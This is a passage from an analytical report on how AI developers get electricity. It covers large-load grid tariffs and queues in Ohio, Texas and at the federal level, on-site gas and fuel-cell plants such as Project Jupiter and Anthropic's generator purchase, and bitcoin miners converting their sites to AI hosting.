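Other utilities and states have chosen different terms. Kentucky Power proposed a 20-year contract for loads of at least 150 MW, under which a customer would be billed for at least 90% of its highest demand, according to a Kentucky Public Service Commission order. A customer that used 1 GW from the first year would be billed for at least 18,000 megawatt-years, almost twice the Ohio floor. It would also have to post collateral of 24 times its highest monthly bill, excluding fuel. These terms would not apply to a 50 MW customer, which falls below the threshold.

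Texas would require much less money. A 2025 law, Senate Bill 6, required the state to write connection standards for new loads of 75 MW or more. The draft rule of March 2026 would require security of $50,000 per megawatt, or $50 million for 1 GW, according to the Compute Law Blog. A 50 MW site would again be exempt. If a customer withdrew, the utility would first recover its costs and then refund only 20% of the rest, according to Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*. If the utility had spent $10 million on a 1 GW project, the customer would get back $8 million of its $50 million. To get a full refund of the remaining security, the customer would have to operate at the contracted peak for five years.

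### How far the queues shrank

AEP Ohio's pipeline fell from more than 30 GW to 13 GW after the tariff took effect, according to BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026). The 13 GW figure dates from the deadline for paying the study fee, before anyone had to sign a contract or post collateral under the new terms. The fee is tiny for a 1 GW project, so the prospect of a 12-year commitment probably drove out many applicants.

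The utility group Exelon had a similar drop when it began requiring customers to sign agreements with credit obligations and revenue commitments. Its "high-probability" data-center load fell from 18 GW at the end of 2025 to about 11 GW in the second quarter of 2026. Its wider pipeline of projects under study fell from about 43 GW to 25 GW.

These totals don't show who left the queue, so a land broker with no tenant counts the same as a start-up with a real project but no cash. BloombergNEF found stronger evidence for financial commitments than for simple maturity requirements, but judged most policies too new to show whether data centers get connected faster.

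A shorter queue may not mean a quick connection. Even after more than half the requests had left its queue, AEP Ohio could serve none of the remaining 13 GW before late 2031. If early applicants decline to sign, AEP Ohio may be able to give their places to customers waiting until 2033, who would then connect about two years sooner.

### Texas and federal rules in 2026

Texas approved its first batch study, called Batch Zero, on June 18, 2026. ERCOT will study the combined effect of all projects in the batch that meet criteria for maturity and commitment. ERCOT's *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026) describes two groups. "Base load" projects have already completed certain studies, and many keep the capacity allocated to them in earlier work. "Studied load" projects have no guaranteed capacity and share what the grid can reliably supply. Early applicants therefore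 keep much of their advantage under the new system.

ERCOT will also offer connections to customers who let it cut their power when local lines are overloaded. This could suit a developer that can pause its training runs, but a company serving users around the clock would find the interruptions harder to accept.

In August, Governor Greg Abbott paused new approvals and ordered an audit of the projects in the queue. Developers, who could previously name just an affiliate, must now disclose each data center's ultimate owner. They must also give details of tax incentives, water use and on-site generation. The pause exempts sites that supply their own power, which gives companies that can build power plants a way around the queue. Facilities with no grid connection generally fall outside the interconnection process anyway, as ERCOT explained in June.

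On the day Texas approved Batch Zero, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission, issued "show cause" orders to PJM and the five grid operators covering the Midwest, the central plains, California, New England and New York. Beveridge & Diamond's *FERC Moves to Speed Interconnection of Data Centers and Other Large Loads* reports FERC's preliminary finding that the operators' rules may be unjust and unreasonable because they don't adequately deal with large loads.

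Each operator had 60 days, until August 17, to defend its existing rules or propose new ones. Operators also had a month to report how they would secure enough generation, according to Baker Botts. The orders do not change any tariff, as Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* notes. In Bloomberg Law's *Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders* (2026), analysts say this cautious approach protects FERC, for now, from lawsuits over the limits of its authority.

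Better rules will also require more accurate forecasts of demand. In September, PJM's independent market monitor told federal regulators that developers had canceled or delayed 4,017 MW of expected data-center load, 42% of the growth that PJM had assumed.

### Do these rules favor incumbents?

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) describes how a firm can gain from higher costs in its own industry. If a rule makes production more expensive for rivals, they produce less and the market price rises. An established firm can profit even if the rule raises its own costs, as long as the price rises by more than its average cost. The firm can profit without driving rivals out of business, and even if it never asked for the rule.

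Ohio's collateral requirement fits this pattern because it adds a cost for unrated developers that highly rated ones avoid, but the cost is modest for a project of this size. At a 10% cost of capital, tying up $553 million costs about $55 million a year. A 1 GW connection supports about 0.83 GW of IT power. Under Epoch AI's model, a data center with that capacity would cost roughly $32 billion to build and equip, or $3.2 billion a year at the same 10%. The collateral adds less than 2% to that annual cost. Even if the price of computing capacity rose by the full amount, incumbents would gain little.

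Timing makes the collateral more of a burden than its annual cost suggests. A customer in AEP Ohio's first group had to provide collateral in early 2026, more than five years before receiving any electricity and perhaps before having a tenant. This combination of sunk costs and uncertainty gives a firm reason to wait. Techstrong IT notes that upfront payments can hurt smaller developers that finance construction themselves and sell the finished data centers to large technology companies. The energy economist Severin Borenstein similarly says in Broadband Breakfast's *Economist Warns Data Center Interconnection Requests May Be Inflated* (2026) that companies with large balance sheets can bear long contracts more easily.

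Frontier training grows so fast that a two-year delay in getting power sets a newcomer back far more than any plausible collateral cost would, so an early place in the queue is a large advantage. AEP Ohio assigned central Ohio projects to 2031 or 2033 strictly by queue order, and Texas is preserving many earlier allocations. But hyperscalers don't hold all the early places. Some belong to speculators, and a newcomer with money may be able to buy a connected site from one of them.

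Exempting existing customers creates a barrier to entry even on Stigler's narrow definition, because newcomers face terms that earlier customers did not. By the time of the Ohio hearings, AEP Ohio had signed agreements to connect 4 GW of data centers by 2030, according to News From The States. Raising the minimum demand from 65% to 85% adds 200 MW for a 1 GW site. This hurts only customers that overestimate their needs, since a site running at full load pays for the whole gigawatt anyway. A start-up with uncertain demand is more likely to overestimate than a company with many other uses for its computers.

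PUCO adopted a settlement from AEP Ohio, the commission's staff, the state's consumer advocate, Walmart and others. It rejected a competing settlement signed by Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Sidecat, an affiliate of Meta. Although Google had resisted the rules, it later became the first company to accept the 12-year terms, which Borenstein thinks may give it a competitive advantage.

Deposits and minimum payments can also help newcomers. When joining the queue is free, hyperscalers also file several requests to see which utility delivers first, according to the McKinsey analysis in ITPro's *Analysts ponder whether big tech is 'overbuilding' as AI infrastructure projects accelerate*. These requests cost them almost nothing and can delay everyone behind them. Under a contract with minimum charges, even a company exempt from collateral has to pay for capacity it reserves but doesn't use. At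 the illustrative rate, a company that signed for three separate gigawatts and used only one would waste about $2.2 billion over 12 years. AEP Ohio lets a customer transfer up to 25% of its capacity to another data center, but not at a profit.

The other defense of these tariffs is that they protect households. Customers share the cost of the grid, so if a data center never opens, everyone else may have to pay for its substation and lines. Minimum payments and collateral reduce that risk. Buckeye Power and AMP, which represent cooperative and public utilities, argued in their *Joint Post-Hearing Brief* (2025) that neither Ohio settlement did enough to stop transmission costs from shifting to others. The tariff also does little about the price of electricity. Existing and expected data-center demand added $29.4 billion to the cost of securing generating capacity in PJM over about four auctions,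 according to the market monitor's figures reported by Reuters.

Anthropic pledged in February 2026 to bear power costs connected with its data centers, and OpenAI made a similar pledge in November. Both can spread these costs over large revenues. If regulators required every developer to do the same, households would benefit, but a newcomer would have to pay them before it had comparable revenue.

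A new AI developer that rents its computers never deals directly with the rules for grid connections and large-load tariffs, but those rules help determine which companies it can rent from. They favor companies with high credit ratings and early places in the queue. Some of the best-placed companies are hyperscalers that also train frontier models or invest in companies that do, so a newcomer may have to rent from a competitor.

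## Technology companies that build and buy their own power plants

A company that can't wait six years for a grid connection can pay for its own power plant. Behind-the-meter power plants, which sit on the customer's side of the grid meter, supply the site directly. Many of these sites also have a grid connection or plan to get one. A fully off-grid site has no grid to fall back on, so it needs enough spare generators and batteries to keep the computers running.

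According to *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, the most popular approach is to use on-site generators until a grid connection is available, as planned at Abilene. The generators can then become backup, as at xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis.

### The routes to a private supply

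A power purchase agreement is a long-term contract in which a company buys electricity from someone else's plant and pays as the plant delivers it. Hyperscalers have often used these contracts to offset the emissions of the local grid that powers their data centers, as Latitude Media explains. Such a contract may pay for a new wind farm, but the data center still has to wait for its grid connection.

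Nuclear deals take longer. As of June 2025, the first new small reactors were still a decade from commercial use, according to The Texas Tribune's *Data centers are building their own gas power plants in Texas* (2025). Restarting a closed reactor takes less time. Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy the output of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which its owner, Constellation, planned to restart by 2028. Constellation took on the cost of the restart, and the power goes to the grid.

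A technology company can also buy an energy developer, along with its staff and unfinished projects. Google completed its purchase of Intersect Power in March 2026 for $4.75 billion plus debt, according to a press release from the seller, Greenbelt Capital Partners (2026). Other companies, such as Anthropic and SpaceX, have bought generators directly.

A company that doesn't want to own a plant can hire a supplier to build and run one on site. Starting in 2028, Chevron will supply Microsoft with 2.67 GW of off-grid gas power in Reeves County, Texas, for 20 years, according to UA.News' *SpaceX likely received first permit for a data center in Texas*. Specialists such as VoltaGrid offer similar contracts with guaranteed capacity and uptime.

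| Route | Paid up front | Who carries the delay risk | When power arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power purchase agreement | Little | The plant's developer for the plant, the buyer for its own grid connection | When the grid can serve the site |
| Nuclear | Little under a purchase contract, billions if the buyer funds construction | The plant's owner or whoever funds it | About 2028 for a restart, mid-2030s for small reactors |
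| Buying an energy developer | The purchase price, plus any debt | The buyer | When the acquired projects are finished |
| Owning generators | About $5 billion per GW of IT power for a complete plant | The buyer | Within weeks for an existing mobile fleet, up to six years for new turbines |
| Supplier-run plant at the site | Little cash, but a long commitment and good credit | Mainly the supplier, as far as its penalties reach | 2028 for Chevron's plant |

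At some of its sites for OpenAI, Oracle signs separate contracts for the data center and the power plant. If only one is ready on time, Oracle may have to pay for it while it sits unused, and penalties may not cover the full cost.

### What an off-grid gigawatt has to get through

The first obstacle is financing. A developer could once secure a gigawatt grid site with a few million dollars, but an off-grid plant costs about $5 billion per GW of IT power. Holbrook and colleagues describe a standoff in which lenders want a long contract with a creditworthy customer, customers want a credible schedule, and the developer can't offer such a schedule until it has paid deposits on equipment. Each month without the money pushes the delivery date back. xAI avoided the problem by funding its own plant, probably with equity.

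Next comes the air permit. Regulators look at a plant's potential to emit, the pollution it would release if it ran flat out all year. For simple gas turbines and engines, the strictest federal review generally starts at 250 tons a year of any one pollutant. A well-controlled plant might emit 0.10 grams of nitrogen oxides (NOx) per kilowatt-hour:

250,000 kW × 8,760 hours × 0.10 g = 219 million g, or about 241 US tons

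A plant four times that size would emit about 965 tons, almost four times the limit. In Dallas and Houston, where the air fails federal ozone standards, the limit is 25 tons, which a plant of the same type would reach at 26 MW. Developers therefore choose their state carefully. xAI's Colossus 2 is in Tennessee, but its power plant is across the border in Mississippi, which let the turbines run for up to a year as "temporary" units without an air permit. Opponents are challenging that exemption in federal court. In Texas, the developer of a proposed 560 MW fuel-cell plant paid a $900 fee and had a permit in 26 days.

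The site then needs gas. A nearby pipeline is of little use without a firm contract, because the pipeline company can cut off customers who don't have one when supplies are tight. Texas developers can often build their own pipelines with approval from a single state agency, and one developer budgeted $120 million for a 31-mile extension. In Louisiana, a 13-mile line to the utility plants that will power Meta's Hyperion campus will take 19 months from federal filing to first gas.

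Equipment is the best-known shortage. Global turbine orders exceed 100 GW against manufacturing capacity of 60 to 70 GW, and average US delivery times have reached six years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic skips six-year waitlist with massive $3.4 billion gas turbine generator deal*. Because data centers compete with utilities for large turbines, AI companies have turned to reciprocating engines, which burn gas in cylinders and are less sought after by utilities. Caterpillar is raising its output of large engines to nearly three times the 2024 level. The power plant and the data center also both need transformers and switchgear.

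Labor is scarce in some trades. The United States has only 10,200 boilermakers, who assemble the pressure parts of the most efficient gas plants. Engines don't need boilermakers, but they do need electricians, who are also in demand at the data center next door. Fuel cells, which make electricity from gas by a chemical reaction, don't require workers from the scarcest trades.

A plant that runs without the grid must handle sudden changes in load and short circuits on its own. Chips training a model all start and stop together, and at Colossus 1 the load jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second. These swings can wear out a turbine's shaft, so xAI installed 150 MW of batteries. On a grid, thousands of heavy spinning machines absorb the swings. They also supply the surge of current that trips a breaker during a short circuit. Turbines and engines can supply five to ten times their normal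 current, but batteries and fuel cells can supply only about 1.2 to 2 times theirs, which may be too little to trip breakers reliably.

Spare capacity adds to the cost of a company's own power plant. The American grid is available about 99.93% of the time, which means around six hours of outages a year. A small solar and battery system that Crusoe and Redwood Materials run in Nevada, with the grid as backup, reached 99.2% over seven months, equivalent to 70 hours of outages a year.

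### Project Jupiter

Oracle is developing Project Jupiter near Santa Teresa, New Mexico, for OpenAI. Holbrook and colleagues put it at 1.3 GW of IT power, with 2.45 GW of generation at the site. Epoch AI estimates the IT power at 1.75 GW. The developers overcame the financing and construction obstacles, then had problems with the permit and the gas supply.

In November 2025 the developers applied to build two gas plants, each with planned emissions just under the 250-ton limit. One could have emitted 521 tons of NOx a year, but the developers promised to keep it below 248.9 tons. State regulators replied that they couldn't enforce a limit with so little margin. The developers lowered the cap for each plant to 245 tons, but after 7,155 public comments and the prospect of a hearing, they withdrew the applications in April 2026. They then applied to use Bloom Energy fuel cells instead, which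 would emit about 37 tons of NOx.

The new design still needed a permit and a pipeline. Stan (2026) reported in *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* that the state twice refused the pipeline's route and that the start date slipped from August 2026 to February 2027. Holbrook and colleagues expect first gas in April or May 2027 and full supply in mid-2028. Oracle has considered trucking in gas at about four times the cost, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline* (2026), a blog post relaying a Bloomberg report.

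The New Mexico Supreme Court halted the permit proceeding in August and let it resume in September, as KSFR's *New Mexico Supreme Court rejects 2 Project Jupiter challenges* (2026) reported. In October, new modeling that the state had requested roughly doubled the expected pollutant concentrations. Oracle then announced changes that would cut annual greenhouse gas emissions from 8.8 million to 5.7 million tons, according to KANW's *Oracle says it will cut Project Jupiter emissions* (2026). The changes gave regulators another design to review.

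Journalists who toured the site that month found the data center buildings nearly finished but no power plant. The plant's site was empty except for a truck carrying eight Bloom tanks, a sample of the roughly 7,000 fuel cells needed, according to KRWG's *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (2026). Oracle could build the data centers first because they don't require the air permit. At Epoch AI's figure of $12 billion per GW, a 1.3 GW campus could have about $16 billion tied up in buildings, land and utility works.

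On November 3 the state and the power developer, Yucca Growth Infrastructure, asked to cancel the permit hearing set for December 7 (KRWG, *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter*, 2026). To avoid a possible denial, Yucca also gave up its right to a decision by November 23, according to Ashraf (*OpenAI-Linked Oracle Data Center Reportedly Faces Fresh Power Permit Delay*). The permit was still under review in mid-November, Oracle confirmed in a statement to KRWG (*Report critical of Project Jupiter back online after attorney’s legal threats*, 2026). Governor-elect Deb Haaland plans to pause large data center development on her first day in office, so the permit decision could slip well into 2027.

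OpenAI's off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, has gone much better. Its first permit covered 709 MW, less than half of what the campus needs. In November 2026 Texas approved 620 gas engines with 2,582 MW of capacity, according to Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*. That is enough for the campus's 1.4 GW of IT power and its cooling, with a good number of spare engines.

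### How much on-site power exists

Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of binding equipment orders for on-site AI power, about 20 GW placed in the second quarter of 2026. They expect on-site plants to support only about 3 GW of IT power in the United States by the end of 2026. Better Data Center Project counts 177 GW of planned gas plants for data centers that secure their own supply. In March, BloombergNEF found 114 GW of on-site gas power planned at data centers, 2 GW operating and about 7.5 GW under construction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026).

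The totals differ mainly because they count projects at different stages. A company can announce a plant or apply for a permit at little cost, but a binding order normally requires a deposit. For example, the Nexus Hubbard campus has a pending air permit for 5,230 MW, but its gas contract would fuel about 750 MW of engines, roughly the capacity it has ordered. A count of plans would probably include the larger number, and a count of orders would include the smaller.

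The 75 GW and the 3 GW also measure different things. Shackelford and Jupiter each have about 1.85 GW of generators per gigawatt of IT power. If the 75 GW is the equipment's rated output, it would support about 40 GW of IT power at that ratio.

SemiAnalysis sells the project-level data behind its totals, so outsiders can't easily check them, and the firm benefits when customers think on-site power is important. BloombergNEF's figure of 2 GW in March makes the estimate of 3 GW by December plausible. The 75 GW figure has less independent support. Even a binding order may not lead to a working plant, since some buyers have ordered turbines without a site for them. I expect much of the 177 GW never to be built, and Fortune (2026) also cautions that not all the plants in BloombergNEF's data are likely to be built.

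### Anthropic's generator orders

OnePWR Solutions, a power supplier in San Antonio, ordered large gas generators from Caterpillar about two years ago but lacked the money to complete the purchase. Anthropic first planned to buy electricity from OnePWR, but in late September 2026 it took over the orders, totaling 1.7 GW, for $3.4 billion (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports*). The price includes engineering and construction work to install the generators. Anthropic did not buy OnePWR or take on its staff, and the generators' location is not public.

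The Financial Times based its report on one person with knowledge of the deal. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to CNA's *Anthropic secures $3.4 billion generator deal for AI data centers, FT reports*, and neither company has confirmed it. Some independent support comes from the investment bank Piper Sandler, which disclosed that it had advised OnePWR on a $3.4 billion sale to "a frontier AI lab", according to Cybernews' *SpaceX and Anthropic are turning to gas to power AI* (2026). The price matches, but the disclosure doesn't name the buyer.

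Anthropic's deal for new generators works out to $2 billion per GW. Talen Energy paid $3.45 billion for 2.6 GW of existing gas plants in the PJM region, or about $1.3 billion per GW. Anthropic therefore paid about 50% more per GW for machines that still had to be installed. But new generators add supply and can go wherever Anthropic has land, gas and a permit, while existing plants already serve other customers and may be far from any site with room for a data center.

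Anthropic had good reason to take over an old order instead of placing a new one. It warns in its IPO documents that transformers, turbines and generators can take years to arrive, according to *Anthropic, 3,4 miliardi per 1,7 GW di generatori a gas* (2026). Owning the machines exposes the company to gas prices, which analysts expect to more than triple in some markets by 2030, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic is spending $3.4 billion on natural gas turbines*.

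### SpaceX and the turbine supply chain

Elon Musk bought APR Energy, a company in Jacksonville, Florida, that has more than 1 GW of mobile turbines and says it can start them in as little as 30 days. The purchase closed in mid-May 2026 without an announcement, and a federal filing lists Musk, not SpaceX, as the buyer, according to Latitude Media. Electrek's *Elon Musk quietly buys a $1 billion gas turbine company* explains that the usually reported price of about $1 billion is inferred from a minority shareholder's disclosures.

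SpaceX has also bought turbines directly. Its IPO filing disclosed an April agreement for about $2 billion of mobile turbines and related equipment, on top of $925 million of turbine purchases through 2029, Gizmodo reported. These sums are modest for SpaceX, whose capital spending was $18.4 billion in a single quarter, according to Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026).

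In August, Musk said that SpaceX would cast turbine blades and vanes itself, because casting limits how fast manufacturers can make turbines. He claimed this could bring turbines online up to 18 months sooner. Some blades take 60 to 90 weeks to make, or about 14 to 21 months. To save the full 18 months, SpaceX would have to eliminate almost the whole wait for these blades, and no other part could delay the turbines.

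SpaceX's next project depends on a different supplier, Bloom Energy. A Texas permit filing proposes about 4.3 GW of Bloom fuel cells for SpaceX's $24 billion data center at Starbase, according to *Bloom Energy Booms On SpaceX’s $24 Billion Data Center Plans* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. That is more than the 3.8 GW of Bloom orders that Holbrook and colleagues had counted in September for all AI data centers. Bloom already has a backlog of about $20 billion, so even a buyer with plenty of cash may have to wait.

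### The hyperscalers

Microsoft has signed for more than 5 GW of on-site generating capacity in 2026, according to Holbrook and colleagues. A Chevron plant accounts for about half, and well over 2 GW comes with data centers that Microsoft leases from companies such as Crusoe. Microsoft still prefers the grid where it is good enough. The company says it chose its Fairwater Atlanta site because utility power there is reliable enough to run its AI chips without on-site generation.

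Google was long the hyperscaler most reluctant to use on-site gas. It is now installing 930 MW of off-grid turbines in Armstrong County, Texas, and plans 900 MW of Bloom fuel cells alongside more than 1 GW of large turbines in Wyoming. It also bought Intersect, a power developer.

Meta has a deal for 300 to 500 MW of small gas engines from Enchanted Rock, but its largest planned campus, Hyperion, will draw from the grid while the utility Entergy builds new gas plants. Amazon's GW Ranch in Texas is one of the few on-site power projects in Cleanview's tracker larger than OpenAI's at Shackelford. At an Amazon site in Hilliard, Ohio, AEP Ohio installed 72.9 MW of Bloom fuel cells, and the city appealed the air permit.

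### What a company should be willing to pay

Holbrook and colleagues argue that almost any price for on-site power is worth paying. They estimate that a gigawatt used to serve AI models can earn $100 billion a year, against about $5 billion for the plant:

payback in days = plant cost ÷ yearly revenue × 365 = 5 ÷ 100 × 365 ≈ 18

With their 90% gross margin, it takes about 20 days. As a rough check on the revenue figure, Anthropic reported $17 billion of revenue in its latest quarter, equivalent to $68 billion a year. If its capacity grew at a steady rate from 1.4 GW at the end of 2025 to the 5 to 6 GW forecast for the end of 2026, it would be about 3.3 GW in August.

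| Anthropic's assumed capacity | Yearly revenue per GW | Payback on a $5 billion plant |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 GW (end of 2025) | $49 billion | 38 days |
| 3.3 GW (August 2026, steady growth) | $21 billion | 89 days |
| 5.5 GW (forecast for end of 2026) | $12 billion | 148 days |

Even the most generous case is only half of SemiAnalysis's figure. Most of the difference probably comes from training and research, which take up most of Anthropic's compute spending and bring in no immediate revenue. If only a third of the 3.3 GW served customers, revenue was about $62 billion a year for each gigawatt that did. $100 billion is therefore conceivable for a gigawatt serving only paying customers, but it is far too high on average across a developer's whole fleet.

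The payback calculation also attributes all the revenue to the power plant, although the chips, buildings and staff are just as necessary, and Anthropic is still losing money overall. It is better to compare having the gigawatt now with having it later. At $21 billion a year, a two-year delay means $42 billion in lost revenue, over eight times the price of the plant. A company that already has customers waiting and chips on order should pay for the plant even if SemiAnalysis's estimate is five times too high.

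### What this means for a newcomer

Companies can get turbines sooner by paying a premium for another buyer's delivery slot. In the clearest public example that Holbrook and colleagues found, a company paid 16% above the fixed price, or 46% once all costs were included, for delivery within a couple of years instead of about five. If generators cost $2 billion per GW, a 46% premium is $0.92 billion per GW, or roughly $0.3 billion for each year saved. One sale can't establish a market price, but this premium is far below even the lowest revenue estimate of $12 billion per GW a year, probably because a turbine produces nothing without a permit, gas and a site.

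Under Stigler's definition, the premium is a barrier to the extent that incumbents avoided it by ordering early. It is small compared with the $38 billion cost of chips and buildings for a gigawatt of IT power. The $5 billion for the plant is a larger obstacle, because a newcomer must raise much of that money before it has revenue. OnePWR had a place in Caterpillar's production schedule but no money to use it, so the place went to Anthropic.

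Renting a power plant only partly lowers the barrier to entry. A supplier such as VoltaGrid can pay for the plant, but its lenders want a customer that will still be paying in ten or twenty years. A start-up without a wealthy backer can't offer that assurance, much as it can't meet AEP Ohio's collateral requirement.

Early movers may also keep an advantage because they already have permits. Texas data centers now have permits for about 26 GW of on-site gas power. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised to pause new data center permits after she takes office on January 19, 2027, but says she can't stop projects that already have them. If she follows through, a newcomer with $5 billion may have to buy a permitted site or build in a state with slower permitting.

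## Bitcoin miners: consolidation around cheap power and the move to AI hosting

Bitcoin miners own many sites that already have the grid connections AI companies are waiting for. Miners run specialized machines that compete to add blocks of transactions to Bitcoin's shared ledger, and the winner of each block collects newly issued bitcoin plus fees. Electricity is their main operating cost, according to the asset manager VanEck's *Mid-February 2026 Bitcoin ChainCheck* (2026). Mining is therefore an earlier case of large-scale computing in which survival depended on cheap power. Many of the surviving miners now lease their sites to AI companies.

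### How the network squeezes out expensive power

Mining machines make guesses, called hashes, at the answer to a puzzle. A miner's chance of winning a block is its share of all the guesses. Bitcoin's software adjusts the puzzle's difficulty every 2,016 blocks, or about two weeks, to keep blocks about ten minutes apart. When miners add machines, blocks arrive too quickly and the difficulty rises. The network pays out about as much bitcoin as before, so each machine earns less.

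On November 27, 2026, a reset raised the difficulty by 7.61% because the previous 2,016 blocks had taken 13 days instead of 14. This cut each machine's income in bitcoin by 7.08%, according to BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026).

The difficulty also adjusts downward, and it fell by 9.13% on November 14 after miners had switched off many machines earlier that month. Teraz.sk's *Bitcoin od začiatku októbra stratil takmer štvrtinu hodnoty* reports that a fixed amount of computing power earned 9.5% more bitcoin than a week before, yet its daily income fell from $31.95 to $30.45. The price of bitcoin was falling faster than the amount earned was rising. Miners with cheap electricity can wait out such a fall, while others have to shut down.

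### What a megawatt-hour earns

Miners measure their income by the hashprice, the dollars earned per day by one petahash per second (PH/s), which is a thousand trillion guesses a second. CoinLab's *Bitcoin hashprice explained* gives the formula:

hashprice = (new bitcoin + fees per block) × blocks per day ÷ network computing power × bitcoin price

On November 30, 2026, a block paid 3.125 new bitcoin and about 0.023 in fees. The network ran at about 1,038,600 PH/s and one bitcoin cost $58,918:

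3.148 × 144 ÷ 1,038,600 × $58,918 ≈ $25.7

The electricity needed depends on the machine's efficiency, measured in joules per terahash (a thousandth of a petahash). At 20 joules per terahash, 1 PH/s draws 20 kilowatts, or 0.48 MWh a day. In general:

income per MWh = hashprice ÷ (0.024 × joules per terahash)

This machine earns about $83 per MWh at a hashprice of $40, and $54 at $25.7. *Luxor Hashrate Lookback Series* (Harper, Dorey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the hashprice reached $40 in late August 2026 for the first time in 220 days. The last column of the table uses the November figures but doubles the number of new bitcoin per block, as if the 2024 halving had not happened.

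| Machine efficiency | Hashprice $25.7 (November 30, 2026) | Hashprice $40 (late August 2026) | Hashprice $51 (November 30, without the 2024 halving) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 joules per terahash | $71 per MWh | $111 per MWh | $142 per MWh |
| 20 joules per terahash | $54 per MWh | $83 per MWh | $107 per MWh |
| 29.5 joules per terahash | $36 per MWh | $56 per MWh | $72 per MWh |

With electricity at $50 per MWh, the oldest type of machine would have lost $14 on every megawatt-hour in November. The middle type would have earned about $4 after paying for electricity, which still had to cover staff, repairs and the machine itself.

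Bitcoin's software halves the reward of new bitcoin per block about every four years. In April 2024 the reward fell from 6.25 to 3.125 bitcoin. At the old reward, even the oldest machine in the table would easily earn enough to cover a $50 electricity price. This comparison somewhat overstates the halving's harm to miners, because a larger reward would have attracted more machines and raised the mining difficulty. The next halving is due around April 2028.

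Miners with similar machines can have different costs because they pay different prices for power. At the end of 2025, IREN and CleanSpark had almost equally efficient fleets, at about 15 and 16 joules per terahash. IREN spent $34,325 on electricity for each bitcoin it mined and CleanSpark spent $52,463, according to *CoinShares 2026 Report* (Butterfill, 2026), a study of listed miners by the asset manager CoinShares.

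### How far mining consolidated

In October 2025, the 14 US-listed miners that JPMorgan tracks had 38% of the Bitcoin network's computing power, according to CoinDesk's *Bitcoin Network Hashrate Took Breather in First Two Weeks of October* (2025). That is an average of less than 3% each. Their combined share is large for a group of public companies, but mining is still far less concentrated than frontier AI.

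Two large operators, Core Scientific and Compute North, filed for bankruptcy in 2022, and VanEck (2026) lists both among the casualties of that year's crypto crash. According to Asianet Newsable's *Bitcoin Mining Faces A Shakeout*, listed miners spent an average of about $75,500 in cash to produce each bitcoin in the second quarter of 2026, and a bitcoin was worth $58,400 at the end of that quarter. AI companies have also tried to buy miners outright. CoreWeave agreed to merge with Core Scientific, but Core Scientific's shareholders rejected the deal in October 2025.

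Mining pools are more concentrated than the ownership of mining sites. A pool combines the guesses of many miners and divides the rewards, so each miner gets a steady income instead of an occasional win. A few pools coordinate most of the network, but they don't have to own machines or power connections, and a dissatisfied miner can switch to another pool. A pool's share of blocks is therefore weak evidence of who controls electricity.

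Even an individual miner's share of mining can overstate its access to power. MARA, the largest listed miner by output at the end of 2025, paid $79.4 million of its $130.1 million quarterly electricity bill through companies that hosted its machines at their grid-connected sites.

New miners also kept appearing where power was cheap. Paraguay, Ethiopia and Oman have joined the ten countries with the most mining, partly because of projects by foreign companies. The scarcity of cheap power determined where mining happened and which firms made money, but it did not limit the industry to a few firms.

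### Why miners turned to AI

By late 2026 the most successful miners were leaving the business. IREN had the lowest electricity cost per bitcoin in Butterfill's study, but AI customers offered more for its power than it could earn from mining, and it plans to stop mining by the end of the year. In the latest quarter its AI cloud revenue rose from $71 million to $200 million while its mining revenue fell from $67 million to $28 million, according to NewsBTC's *IREN's Bitcoin Mining Revenue Falls as AI Cloud Sales Nearly Triple* (2026).

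CoinShares estimates that AI earns these companies about $1.5 million a year in profit per megawatt, compared with $500,000 for mining, according to The Block's *Bitcoin price recovery unlikely to lure AI-focused miners back, CoinShares says* (2026). The mining figure looks high for November. A miner using 15-joule-per-terahash machines and paying $50 per MWh would make about $490,000 per megawatt a year after electricity costs at a hashprice of $38, but only about $190,000 at $25.7.

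CoinShares' *Bitcoin Miners Already Owned What the AI Economy Is Short Of* argues that AI companies lack connected sites more than they lack chips. CoinShares sells a fund that invests in miners, so it has an interest in this view, but miners' spending supports the argument. Core Scientific paid $41.9 million to cancel an order for some of the most efficient mining machines ever made. The company was losing money on mining and ran its remaining machines only to use electricity it had already committed to buy.

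Some mines are poorly suited to AI, which needs fast data links and almost continuous power, whereas mining can stop when electricity is expensive and, in some places, can run on satellite internet. MARA, for example, has placed containers of about 10 MW at the edges of the grid, where they would be of little use to an AI tenant. Schwab Asset Management's *Bitcoin Mining Economics and the Pivot to AI* argues that mining can still make money from power that AI leaves unused at off-peak hours. Large sites with reliable grid connections and fiber nearby are therefore the most likely to switch from mining to AI.

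### What a conversion takes

A bitcoin mine can be little more than a row of ventilated sheds. AI chips sit in much denser racks, which need liquid cooling, and AI tenants expect backup power because an outage interrupts training or cuts off users. Converting a mine to AI hosting also requires fiber and usually new buildings.

Butterfill puts mining infrastructure at $0.7 million to $1 million per megawatt and AI infrastructure at $8 million to $15 million. CleanSpark expects to spend $10 million to $12 million per megawatt on its first AI campus, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *CleanSpark secures USD 6.6 billion AI data center lease*. Hut 8 has raised $7.5 billion for 597 MW at two sites, according to Zacks' *HUT Q3 Earnings Call Focuses on AI Expansion and Project Financing*. That comes to $12.6 million per megawatt.

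The old buildings are therefore worth less than a tenth of what an AI site usually costs. Converting a site mostly saves time, because the land, substation and power contract are already there.

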